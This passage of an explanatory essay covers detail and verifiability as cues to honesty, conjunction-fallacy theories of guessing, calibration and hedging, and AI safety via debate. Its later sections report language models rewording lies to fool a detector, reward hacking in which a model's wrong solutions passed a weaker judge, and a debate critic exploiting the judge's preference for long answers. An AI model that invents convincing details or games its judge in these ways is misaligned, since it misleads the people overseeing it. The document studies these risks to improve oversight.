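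In four of the nine studies, a comparison group judged honesty in any way it liked and did hardly better than chance each time. When the researchers used a cutoff from one study to convert the ratings in another into verdicts of true or false, verdicts based on detail were right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for direct judgments of honesty. The other five studies had no such comparison group, so they don't show that judging by detail beats intuition. Three of them compared detail with other cues, and one of these found that detail separated truths from lies far better than averted eyes did.

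Another of the five used the method in live interviews. Four interviewers spoke to 23 honest people and 21 liars, scored each person's detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They correctly judged 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, so an honest person was nearly three times as likely to get a high score (91%) as a liar (33%). If half of all speakers are lying, a speaker with a high score has about a 73% chance of being honest. This is useful evidence but a poor basis for a conviction, and it comes from only 44 interviews.

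The last two studies tested whether people judge better by detail alone or by detail combined with emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of gaps in memory. People using detail alone were more accurate in both, at 59% against 54% in Study 8 and 66% against 59% in Study 9. In Study 9, people judging by detail alone also had a fixed rule for turning a score into a verdict.

Zickfeld and Elbæk repeated both comparisons with 549 new participants in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (2025). With the fixed rule, judgments based on detail alone were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the combination of signs. This reproduced the result of Study 9, but the advantage was less than half as large and the statistical evidence for it was weak. Without the rule, judgments based on detail alone were right 62.4% of the time, slightly worse than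 the combination, so the result of Study 8 did not replicate. Neither comparison tests whether judging by detail beats unguided intuition.

Lob and colleagues did test that. In three experiments with 109, 88 and 144 people, those who judged by detail were more accurate than those who judged as they pleased. Verschuere worked on these studies too, so they are not fully independent. The method worked no worse with videos than with transcripts. But when the videos showed honest people looking away and liars keeping eye contact, this behaviour still somewhat influenced people who were supposed to attend only to detail.

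Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people which signs they thought gave liars away, then had them judge true and false stories from people's lives. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs rated true stories as slightly more credible, but did not rate false stories as less credible. If this finding generalizes, knowing what honest statements sound like will make people fairer to honest speakers but not much harder to fool.

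All of this research concerns people describing something they did or claim to have done. Verschuere and colleagues warn that detail may not be a sign of honesty in other settings, and that liars with more at stake than a student in an experiment may add details on purpose. The warehouse alarm is one of those other settings, because the speaker who blames a hurried technician was not there and is working out what happened from the evidence. An honest speaker in that position has no memory of the event to supply details that a dishonest one would lack. The judge should therefore learn much less from the number of details in an explanation than from the number in an eyewitness report.

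### Details that somebody could check

Liars who add plenty of detail may still be careful about which kind they add. Investigators using the verifiability approach, which goes back to work by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher in 2014, look for details that somebody could check, such as meeting a named person, doing something in view of a security camera, or paying by card. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* explains that liars want to seem forthcoming without being caught, so they favour details that nobody can confirm or refute. Honest people usually give both checkable and uncheckable details.

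The campus statements provide some direct evidence for this. Trained coders found an average of 8.3 checkable details in each honest statement and 3.5 in each false one. When Verschuere and colleagues asked ordinary people to judge only whether the details could be checked, the resulting verdicts were right 69% to 70% of the time, a little more often than verdicts based on detail in general. The method also works better when investigators explain it to the person they are interviewing. Honest people then have a reason to mention a receipt or a colleague they met, while liars have nothing comparable to add.

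Unreliable speakers supply checkable details less often than reliable ones, so these details can raise belief in the core claim even before anyone checks them. This is true only while liars expect somebody to check. A liar who knows that nobody will look at the camera footage can mention the camera freely.

Suppose the stranger who calls Linda a bank teller also says which evening class she attends. There are ten classes, all equally likely, and the class has nothing to do with her job. A reliable stranger names the right one and an unreliable stranger guesses. Both kinds of stranger name a class, so hearing one named leaves the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 0.25. If the judge then finds her name on that class's register, the probability rises to 0.70, because a guess would have been wrong nine times out of ten. If her name isn't there, the stranger must be unreliable, and the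 probability falls back to 0.10.

Checking a detail that was likely all along achieves much less. The liar who always calls Linda a feminist left the probability of "bank teller" at 0.237. If the judge confirms that Linda is a feminist, that probability rises only to 0.25, the same as for a stranger who never mentioned it. The rise is small because the liar had a 90% chance of passing that check by luck. The details that most make a story feel right are often ones a listener would have guessed, so confirming them proves little about the speaker.

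A well-informed liar can also pass the harder check. An unreliable stranger who has seen the class register can easily name the right class, so confirming the class leaves the probability at 0.25. The judge learns only that the stranger has seen the register or knows how Linda spends her evenings, and neither is evidence of where she works.

### When a language model supplies the detail

Both reasons why liars give less detail depend on the liar being a person. A language model has no memory of the events in either a true story or a false one, so a false story takes it no more effort to tell. It can produce a paragraph of details about a technician as easily as a single sentence. And it will avoid details that can be checked only if its training or instructions lead it to.

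Recent experiments suggest that detail does fail as a sign of honesty in these conditions. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that people judging by detail did no better than chance once a language model had rewritten the false stories to convince human readers. Verschuere had helped to develop the method of judging by detail, so the result does not come from a hostile critic.

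People can disguise lies too, but a language model may be better at it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports on 501 attempts to fool an automated lie detector. The detector accepted about 91% of false stories that a language model had reworded, compared with 53% of those that people had reworded. The language model was much worse at making true stories look false, succeeding only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for people. Its changes seem to have made almost any story look more honest, true or false. Because the detector was automated, the 91% is not an estimate of how often human readers would be fooled.

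*A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* compares true and false Portuguese news articles written by people and by three language models. The models' false articles were more formal, more positive and better organised than those written by people. The researchers suggest this could make them more believable, but comparing wording can't show whether readers believed them.

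The experiments with reworked stories began with lies that people had written, so they don't show how well a model invents a false account from nothing. Readers also had no way to check the stories and could judge only the wording. On that evidence, a reader shouldn't treat rich detail from a language model as a sign of honesty in the way an interviewer might treat a student's detailed description of the last fifteen minutes.

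A check can reveal the same things whoever wrote the account. If a model invents a work sheet, looking for the sheet exposes the invention however fluent the story was, and in a debate the opponent could ask for it. But a model with access to the warehouse's records is like the stranger who has seen the class register. It could correctly name the technician on duty, the model of the alarm and the date of the last inspection, and still be wrong about the connector, because those details would be the same whether the cause was a loose connector or a power fault. A judge with time for only one check should choose a detail that would probably be false if the core claim were false, such as the claim that someone photographed the loose connector before it was repaired.

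## Why a hedged answer can look weaker than a specific one

"Something disabled the alarm" is certain to be true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what went wrong. A useful statement has to rule out some possible answers to the question. The more it rules out, the more informative it is, but usually the less likely it is to be right. Hedging makes a speaker more likely to be right but less informative, so a listener who wants a definite answer may prefer a bolder speaker.

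### The maxim of value

In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman discussed a trade-off between two of Grice's rules of conversation: say only what is true, and say as much as the listener needs. A speaker who is unsure of the facts can't fully obey both, because the only statements guaranteed to be true are empty ones, such as "inflation will continue so long as prices rise". Tversky and Kahneman suggested that such a speaker could instead follow a "maxim of value" and choose the message with the highest expected value, which is the value of the information if it is true multiplied by the probability that it is true.

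"Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) notes that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Suppose the narrow forecast has a 60% chance of being right and would be worth 10 to a business if right, while the wide one has a 90% chance and would be worth 5. The narrow forecast then has an expected value of 6 and the wide one 4.5. Similarly, when something moves in the dark, "dog" may be a sensible guess when "beagle" would be rash and "animal" too cautious.

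If someone asked what Linda is up to these days, "feminist bank teller" could reasonably be a better reply than "bank teller". It gives much more information about her and may be only a little less likely. But Tversky and Kahneman argued that this doesn't fully explain the conjunction fallacy. People asked to rank statements by probability are unlikely to think they should rank them by how informative they are, and the fallacy also appears in numerical estimates and bets, where the rules of conversation don't apply. Still, they thought a preference for informative statements might make the conjunction rule harder to notice.

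### A theory of guessing

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) develop the idea into a formal theory and argue that it explains much more of the fallacy. They begin with Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Going by what similar applicants have done, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, even though it has a 62% chance of being right. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, even though it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard".

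In their theory, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth more if it rules out more of the possible answers. The expected value of a guess is:

P(guess) × J^(share of possible answers ruled out)

J is a number that measures how much the guesser cares about informativeness. If J is 1, only probability matters. As J rises, the best guess becomes more specific:

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Best guess when J is |
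|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four schools | 1 | 0 | Below 1.67 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | Between 1.67 and 2.80 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | Between 2.80 and 10.25 |
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | Above 10.25 |

"Harvard" is never the best guess, because "Yale" rules out just as much and is more likely to be right.

For Linda, Dorst and Mandelkern assume that people are wondering both whether she is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller. That gives four possible answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them, and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04, the values are:

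Bank teller: 0.05 × J^(1/2)

Feminist bank teller: 0.04 × J^(3/4)

The longer answer has the higher value when J^(1/4) is greater than 0.05 / 0.04, or 1.25, which means J must exceed about 2.44. If J is 3, for example, "feminist bank teller" is worth 0.091 and "bank teller" 0.087. The longer answer is then the better of the two, but neither is a good guess about Linda, since "feminist but not a bank teller" rules out just as much as "feminist bank teller" and is far more probable.

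The threshold depends heavily on how likely the added detail is, given the rest. These figures imply that 80% of bank tellers like Linda are feminists. With the 0.02 and 0.01 used earlier to illustrate confirmation, the share is 50% and J would have to exceed 16. Nobody has measured J directly, so the theory can't predict how many people will commit the fallacy in a particular problem, only that more will when the detail is likely given the rest.

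Some of the evidence fits this theory well. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Tentori and Crupi about a man called Mark and a lottery with 100 tickets. The more tickets Mark held, the more often people said he was more likely to be a scientist who would win the lottery than to be a scientist. The theory can also explain why the error halved when the man over 55 was a stranger rather than the man who had the heart attack. If 80% of men with heart attacks are over 55, the longer statement is the better guess once J exceeds 2.44. If he is a stranger with a 30% chance of being over 55, J must exceed about 123. Unlike averaging, the theory allows a combination to rank above both its parts, as it did for the runner, because each achievement makes the other likely.

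The violinist experiment is harder to explain, because people preferred the music lessons to the umbrella even though the music lessons were less probable. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that a detail adds informativeness only if it helps to answer a question people might sensibly ask. They doubt, for instance, that anyone would wonder whether Linda has at least seven eyelashes. That may explain the umbrella, but it is less convincing for the Swiss problem, since it is as natural to ask whether someone can drive as whether they can ski.

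The theory also predicts fewer errors when people estimate how many women like Linda fit each description, because one number rules out as many alternatives as another. Asking for counts does reduce the error. But the same reasoning applies to percentages, and most students still committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages for the health survey.

Dorst and Mandelkern reply to Tversky and Kahneman that people judge how good guesses are whenever they think or talk about something uncertain, often using the same words they use for probability. "What's most likely?" is an ordinary way to ask for a guess. On this view, the student who objected that the researchers had only asked for an opinion was describing the task accurately. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people reason badly when they bet on the longer statement, but trace the mistake to a habit that is useful in most conversations.

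### Objections and other theories

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but rejects the formula, partly because of how it treats people who have no evidence favouring any outcome. If J is 4, such a guesser is indifferent between "heads" and "heads or tails" for a coin toss, but must prefer to name exactly four numbers for a die roll. Skipper finds this odd, because someone who is neutral about risk in the first case should be neutral in the second.

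Another objection involves a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning and Phil Mickelson has 1%. With J set to 5, the formula ranks "Woods" above "Woods or Mickelson" if one other player has the remaining 1%, but reverses that ranking if at least 157 players share it. Skipper argues that the number of hopeless competitors shouldn't affect which guess is better, but admits that not everyone will agree.

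Skipper's own formula replaces the share of answers ruled out with a logarithm:

P(guess) × J^log(number of possible answers / number the guess includes)

With natural logarithms, J is about 2.72 for someone who is neutral about risk. A guess is then worth its probability times the number of possible answers, divided by the number of answers it includes. "Bank teller" is worth 0.05 × 4 / 2, or 0.10, and "feminist bank teller" is worth 0.04 × 4 / 1, or 0.16. A risk-neutral guesser therefore prefers the longer answer whenever the added detail is more likely than not, given the rest. The objections change the thresholds but don't remove the reason for preferring "feminist bank teller".

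Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, do without J. They allow a guess unless another is better in either probability or specificity and no worse in the other. This rule still excludes "Harvard" and "not Yale", with fewer assumptions. But it can't rank "feminist bank teller" against "bank teller", because the first is more specific and the second more probable. The theory explains why reasonable people might disagree about which guess is better, but not why most choose the longer one.

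In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) propose that a guess is a short summary of everything the speaker thinks might happen. Suppose someone gives Germany a 45% chance of winning the football World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be right than "Germany", but it misleads the listener into thinking Italy has a better chance than France. "Any of them could win" is certain to be right, but it suggests the four teams have similar chances.

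In their model, a listener assumes that each possibility the speaker mentions is more likely than each one left out (twice as likely, in the Linda example). A good guess leads the listener to probabilities close to the speaker's own. Both statements about Linda are poor guesses by this standard, because both suggest that she probably works in a bank. "Bank teller" is worse because it also raises the probability that she is a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If there is a 60% chance that Linda is a feminist and a 5% chance that she is a bank teller, the mismatch is 0.89 for "bank teller" and 0.72 for "feminist bank teller", where zero is a perfect match.

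The researchers tested the model with boxes of 12 coloured balls. In one study, 64 people completed a sentence saying which colour a ball drawn from the box would probably be, and could name as many colours as they liked. Naming all four colours would always have been right, but this was the most common choice only when the colours were equally frequent. In 98% of the guesses, every colour people named was at least as frequent as every colour they left out. Random guesses would have met this standard 41% of the time.

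One pattern counts against Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. When a box held five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the fourth, people tended to name one colour or three. Few named two, perhaps because that would have suggested a difference between two equally common colours. The formula can't favour both a shorter and a longer guess over the one in between. Across the group, the summary model fitted the results better, although the trade-off formula was the best fit for more individuals (27 against 15).

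Another 36 people saw a guess and judged which of two boxes the speaker had been looking at. Their average answers correlated with the model's predictions at about 0.8. They drew strong conclusions even from a guess that named all four colours, which is certain to be right for either box. A speaker who lists every possibility may therefore give the impression that all of the possibilities are about equally likely.

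Not everyone cares about informativeness, though. In two further studies, 77 people rated ready-made guesses about the boxes, and a model based only on probability was the best fit for about half of the participants.

### Precise answers that turn out wrong

People can prefer a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), asked people to rank estimates of various quantities. Quillien and colleagues ran a similar study, in which 98 participants imagined that two research assistants had estimated the number of countries in the United Nations, which is 193. One assistant had said "40 to 300" and the other "165 to 185". Only the first range contains the right answer, but 76% of participants preferred the second.

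This preference is often sensible. The second range misses by only eight countries, while the first is too wide to be very useful. For the same reason, 60% of participants preferred "7 to 9 months" to "12 to 30 months" as an estimate of a horse's pregnancy, which lasts 11 months. But a near miss is useful only when one answer can be close to another. If a power fault disabled the alarm, blaming a loose connector is wrong, no matter how precisely the speaker describes the technician's visit.

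The experiment also suggests that listeners expect fairly narrow ranges. In the summary model that best fitted the choices, listeners treated a range as if it had only about a 50% chance of containing the true value. Speakers seem to give ranges of about that width even when asked for wider ones. In one study by Yaniv and Foster (1997), people were asked for ranges they were 95% sure of, but only about 45% of those ranges contained the right answer.

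Psychologists usually call this overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster instead suggest judging ranges partly by how well they communicate, and Mandelkern and Dorst attribute narrow ranges to a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. If listeners expect a 50% range and an honest speaker gives a true 95% range, the model implies that the speaker will seem almost three times as uncertain as they are. Stating the confidence level should help prevent this.

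Speakers who know little face a harder choice, because an answer broad enough to be safe would tell the listener almost nothing. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people make their answers as broad as they liked and found that they still often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little. Allowing people to say "don't know" let them avoid giving either kind of answer.

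### How people react to different kinds of hedging

Research on advice suggests that listeners object to some kinds of hedging more than others. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice, predicted an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. The table applies the different forms of hedging to the alarm. The result for "probably" comes from Chicago Booth's summary of the same research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

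| Kind of hedge | Example | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty | "I'm not sure what caused it" | People preferred a confident adviser |
| Range | "It failed between 9 pm and midnight" | No general dislike |
| Numerical probability | "There is a 60% chance that it was a power fault" | No general dislike |
| Comparison | "A power fault is more likely than a loose connector" | No general dislike |
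| "Probably", from an otherwise confident adviser | "It was probably a power fault" | Some dislike |

When people had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice over one who gave certain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that adding a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value, tended to make a numerical forecast more persuasive. In all but one of the studies where people chose between their own forecast and the adviser's, they picked the adviser's more often when it had an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

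These results can be reconciled with the preference for "165 to 185" over "40 to 300", because a forecast with an interval around it still contains a best estimate and "40 to 300" does not. The same difference may explain why people dislike "I'm not sure" but accept a 60% probability.

Dorst and Mandelkern's formula shows how much this could matter for the alarm. The earlier figures were 0.60 for a power fault, 0.25 for a loose connector and 0.15 for everything else, which makes three possible answers. If the hedging speaker seems to be saying that it could have been anything, the answer is certain to be right but rules nothing out, so its value is 1. "A loose connector" rules out two of the three causes and has a value of:

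0.25 × J^(2/3)

This is greater than 1 once J exceeds 8. A judge who cares enough about informativeness would then prefer the loose connector, despite thinking it has only a 25% chance of being right. If the judge instead understands the hedged answer as a guess that a power fault was to blame, its value is:

0.60 × J^(2/3)

That is higher than the value of the loose connector, whatever J is. A speaker who hedges should therefore name the most likely cause first and then say how uncertain it is.

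The advice experiments may make hedging look safer than it would be in an argument about the alarm. People expect the future to be uncertain, so an adviser who gives a probability for next week's match doesn't seem ignorant. But the alarm has already failed, and a listener may think a competent investigator should know why. The experiments also used human advisers, and people may judge a hedging AI system differently. AI judges may also react differently from human ones.

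### When confidence backfires

Confident speakers can lose a lot of credibility once a mistake comes to light. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness was wrong about when a thief had left a room.

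Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness made no error, but less credible when the witness made the error. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. That comparison rests on only about a dozen students per version.

In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the uncertain witness more credible. The confident witness's mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that this witness could be sure and still be wrong.

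In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that whom people believed depended on calibration, or how well a speaker's confidence matches how often they are right, and not on confidence or accuracy alone. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four more experiments, in which adults distrusted badly calibrated speakers but children aged five and six did not.

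But listeners can punish false confidence only if they discover the mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility, while accurate advisers gained from showing confidence. When information about accuracy was unavailable or hard to get, people went back to relying on confidence. A speaker who falsely blames the technician therefore has little to lose by sounding certain if nobody will check the story, but could lose a lot if the judge finds even a minor detail false.

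### What a judge should reward

Rewarding certainty encourages speakers to exaggerate, while rewarding caution encourages them to say nothing useful. A judge can avoid both problems by asking for a probability and scoring it once the truth is known. One possible score is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

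Suppose a speaker is right 60% of the time. If the speaker always states 60%, the error is 0.16 when the claim is true and 0.36 when it is false, so the expected error is:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

If the speaker states 95% instead, the error falls to 0.0025 when the claim is true but rises to 0.9025 when it is false:

0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 ≈ 0.36

More generally, if the true probability is p and the speaker states q, the expected squared error is:

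p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when the speaker states the true probability. Claiming too little confidence also makes the score worse, although stating 50% when the true probability is 60% raises the expected error only from 0.24 to 0.25. The first part is smaller for speakers who know more. Someone who is right 90% of the time and says so has an expected error of 0.09, so a speaker can't get the best scores by hedging about everything.

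For the alarm, the judge should score both speakers on the same statement, such as "a power fault caused it". If the true probability is 60%, the hedging speaker has an expected error of 0.24. The other speaker, who is sure that the connector was loose, might give a power fault a 5% chance, for an expected error of 0.24 + 0.55², or about 0.54.

Scoring each speaker on a different statement would be unfair. Someone who correctly gave the whole story about the hurried technician a 5% chance would have an expected error of only 0.05, because it is easy to be nearly sure that such a detailed story is false.

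A single score is also a poor guide to honesty. When the claim is true, which in this example is 60% of the time, a speaker who states 95% scores better than one who states 60%. After ten separate questions of this kind, the speaker who states 60% has about an 83% chance of being ahead. Scoring therefore works best when the same speaker answers many questions whose answers eventually become known.

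If the judge never learns why the alarm failed, they cannot score the speakers' answers, but they can still ask what each speaker's confidence is based on. An inconclusive log is a good reason to stop at 60%. A speaker who is certain that a technician made a mistake needs evidence of it.

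## Whether debate rewards the detailed falsehood

In a debate, the speaker who blames the technician has an opponent who can demand that evidence. Supporters of debate hope that this will be enough to defeat invented stories. The worry is that debaters trained to win will instead learn to invent, for these reasons:

1. Judges partly reward plausibility.
2. Fitting details make an answer more plausible.
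3. A dishonest debater can choose any details it likes, while an honest one can use only what it knows.
4. The opponent's reply does not undo the effect.

If all four are true, a false answer with invented details will sometimes beat a true answer without them, and training on judges' verdicts will reward debaters for inventing details. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a theoretical paper from 2019, raised the same general concern that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

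### Plausibility and the choice between answers

Judges seem to reward rhetoric as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tactics moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, although the rules barred both sides from making up facts. Irving and colleagues had already listed belief bias among their worries about debate. People with this bias judge an argument by whether it fits their beliefs, not by its logic.

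The evidence that details help is less direct. Most experiments on the conjunction fallacy compare a detailed account with its own core claim. A debate judge chooses between rival answers, so details matter only if they make one core claim seem more likely than the other. The 1983 problem about John P. comes closer, because adding a motive made more students rank the killing above the rival possibility that he was a drug addict. But nobody was arguing for that possibility, so the result doesn't show whether the motive would still have had this effect after an opponent replied.

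### The risk of exposure

The main answer to this worry is Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Each added detail is another statement the opponent can show to be false, and it must also fit everything else the judge might learn.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. In one example, the honest player says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, has to explain the green and says that it is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a certain thin rectangle. The liar then has to invent another explanation, and the players continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which one of them can reveal to the judge. In informal play, the honest player usually won.

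A simple model shows when this risk outweighs the benefit of detail. Suppose that a liar invents five details and the opponent has a 20% chance of exposing each one, independently of the others. The chance that the whole account survives is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the opponent can check only one of the five, the account survives 80% of the time.

Whether the liar should take the risk depends on how much the details help. Suppose the false answer wins 30% of debates when the liar gives no details, and 60% when the liar gives all five and the opponent exposes none. The table compares two judges. The first always votes against a debater caught in a lie, while the second treats the lie as a minor slip, so a liar who is caught still wins half the time.

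| Details the opponent can check | Chance that the account survives | Liar's chance of winning if exposure is fatal | Liar's chance of winning if exposure is minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| One | 80% | 48% | 58% |
| Three | 51% | 31% | 55% |
| Five | 33% | 20% | 53% |

The five details always help the liar with the lenient judge, but with the strict judge they help only if the opponent can check three or fewer. Five checkable details would hurt the liar only if the chance of winning after exposure fell below about 15%.

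More generally, when exposure is fatal, a detail with a chance e of exposure is worth adding only if it multiplies the liar's chance of winning by more than:

1 / (1 − e)

For a 20% risk, this is 1.25, so the detail has to raise the chance of winning by more than a quarter. A detail that nobody can check is worth adding if it helps at all.

The model favors the honest side by assuming that each detail must be disproved independently. The technician's name, the new battery and the time of the visit might all depend on one missing work sheet. If the opponent has a 20% chance of finding it, the liar runs the same 20% risk by giving all three details as by giving one.

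*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) traces the strict rule to the original debate proposal. The paper notes that if lies really are easier to refute, the rule implies that the best debaters should never lie. But a dishonest opponent can also exploit the rule. Suppose an honest debater offers five true details, and the opponent has a 5% chance of persuading the judge that each one is false. The judge then accepts all five only 77% of the time, so the honest debater may learn to say as little as possible.

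### What an honest debater can say

A dishonest debater has more details to choose from, but an honest one doesn't have to be vague. A speaker who suspects a power fault may be sure that the evidence favours it over a loose connector without knowing which breaker tripped. If the probability is 0.60 for a power fault and 0.25 for a loose connector, "a power fault is the better-supported answer" is a much safer claim than "a power fault caused it".

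The honest debater can also be specific about the evidence instead of the event. It can quote the last entry in the alarm's log, give the date of the last battery change on file, and point out that the file has no work sheet for that evening. The judge can check these details. They may be less vivid than the story of a technician in a hurry, but they give the judge a reason to doubt that the technician came.

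Freedom to invent details doesn't always make a debater more convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. But when judges compared arguments in pairs, they rated the ones that contradicted the models' beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

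How much a debater is hurt by honestly admitting uncertainty depends partly on who picks the answers. In many experiments, the researchers assign the true answer to one debater and a false one to the other. The judge knows that one of them is right, so any doubt one debater admits seems to favor the other. This setup is a poor model of the alarm case if neither debater's answer is the real cause, or if the evidence can't settle the matter.

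Irving and colleagues instead let debaters choose their own answers. Both could say that nobody can tell what disabled the alarm, and if that is right, neither has to defend a story. But they would have to show that their ignorance was justified. In one of the paper's examples, two debaters have at most 100 moves to settle who would win a long board game. One claims that 100 moves are too few, then tries to prolong the game while the other tries to win quickly. The claim of ignorance was justified if the game is still unfinished after 100 moves, and wrong if it ends in time.

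A similar test would work for the alarm. The debater who says that nobody can tell could challenge the other to produce one piece of evidence that is much more likely with a loose connector than with a power fault. A photograph of the loose connector would refute the claim that nobody can tell, but the technician's hurry alone would not. Irving and colleagues warned that researchers would notice debaters pleading ignorance too often, but might not notice debaters who should have pleaded ignorance and got away with a confident answer.

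Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee honesty either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models asked which side they wanted to defend tended to choose the one that suited the judge they had been told about, rather than the one they had favoured beforehand. Debaters who learn that a judge likes definite stories may choose to tell such stories.

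### When the reply does not work

An opponent can expose a false detail and still lose. Irving and colleagues proposed that showing a flaw in one of the other side's arguments should be enough to win, even if that side made several, but they expected some judges to find this rule unnatural. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one. In the alarm case, the opponent might prove that no technician was there at 9:40 pm, and the judge might still picture a careless repair at some other hour.

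A reply can also fail to address the judge's actual concern. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science. A layperson who was present throughout picked the liar as the honest one because they had simply misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know this, so never corrected the misunderstanding. The organisers let a judge ask questions during the next debate.

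Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. An honest debater would help a judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look. A judge who readily accepts misleading evidence, and resists arguments against it, could end up further from the truth than before. Debate may therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and add that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

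Sometimes the opponent doesn't know enough to help the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent who has never seen the maintenance records can say that the technician's visit sounds invented, but the judge can notice that without the opponent's help.

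### What training teaches debaters

Whether debaters learn to make things up depends on what training rewards. Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, which they used to measure accuracy but not to train the debaters. One language model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged them. When the first model had no opponent, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking.

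The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which won when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the known answers supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. But the word limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

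This supports part of the worry. The debater meant to protect the judge learned in training to exploit the fact that the judge overvalued length. But length is different from fitting detail, and a mathematical solution leaves little room for vivid inventions about people and motives, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn to make up a hurried technician.

The way a judge records the result also matters. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, a debater with a weak case has nothing to lose by gambling on a lie. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could instead give a score between −1 and 1, with the opponent receiving the opposite score. Suppose that an honest debater with the weaker case would lose narrowly, at −0.2. An invented story would win narrowly, at 0.2, in 40% of debates and lead to exposure and a score of −1 in the other 60%. Under a simple win-or-lose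 rule, lying raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to 40%. With scores, its average result falls from −0.2 to:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.52

This removes the reason to gamble only if the judge discovers the lie often enough and marks it down heavily.

### Quotations and commitments

Some debate rules are meant to show the judge which details have proof behind them. When a source is too long for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal short parts of it, provided those parts can't be faked. They point out that without some such rule, it would be useless to debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters had seen. In debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters could quote evidence and the judge could respond between turns. In the alarm case, a debater could quote a work sheet if it was real, but could present an invented one only in their own words.

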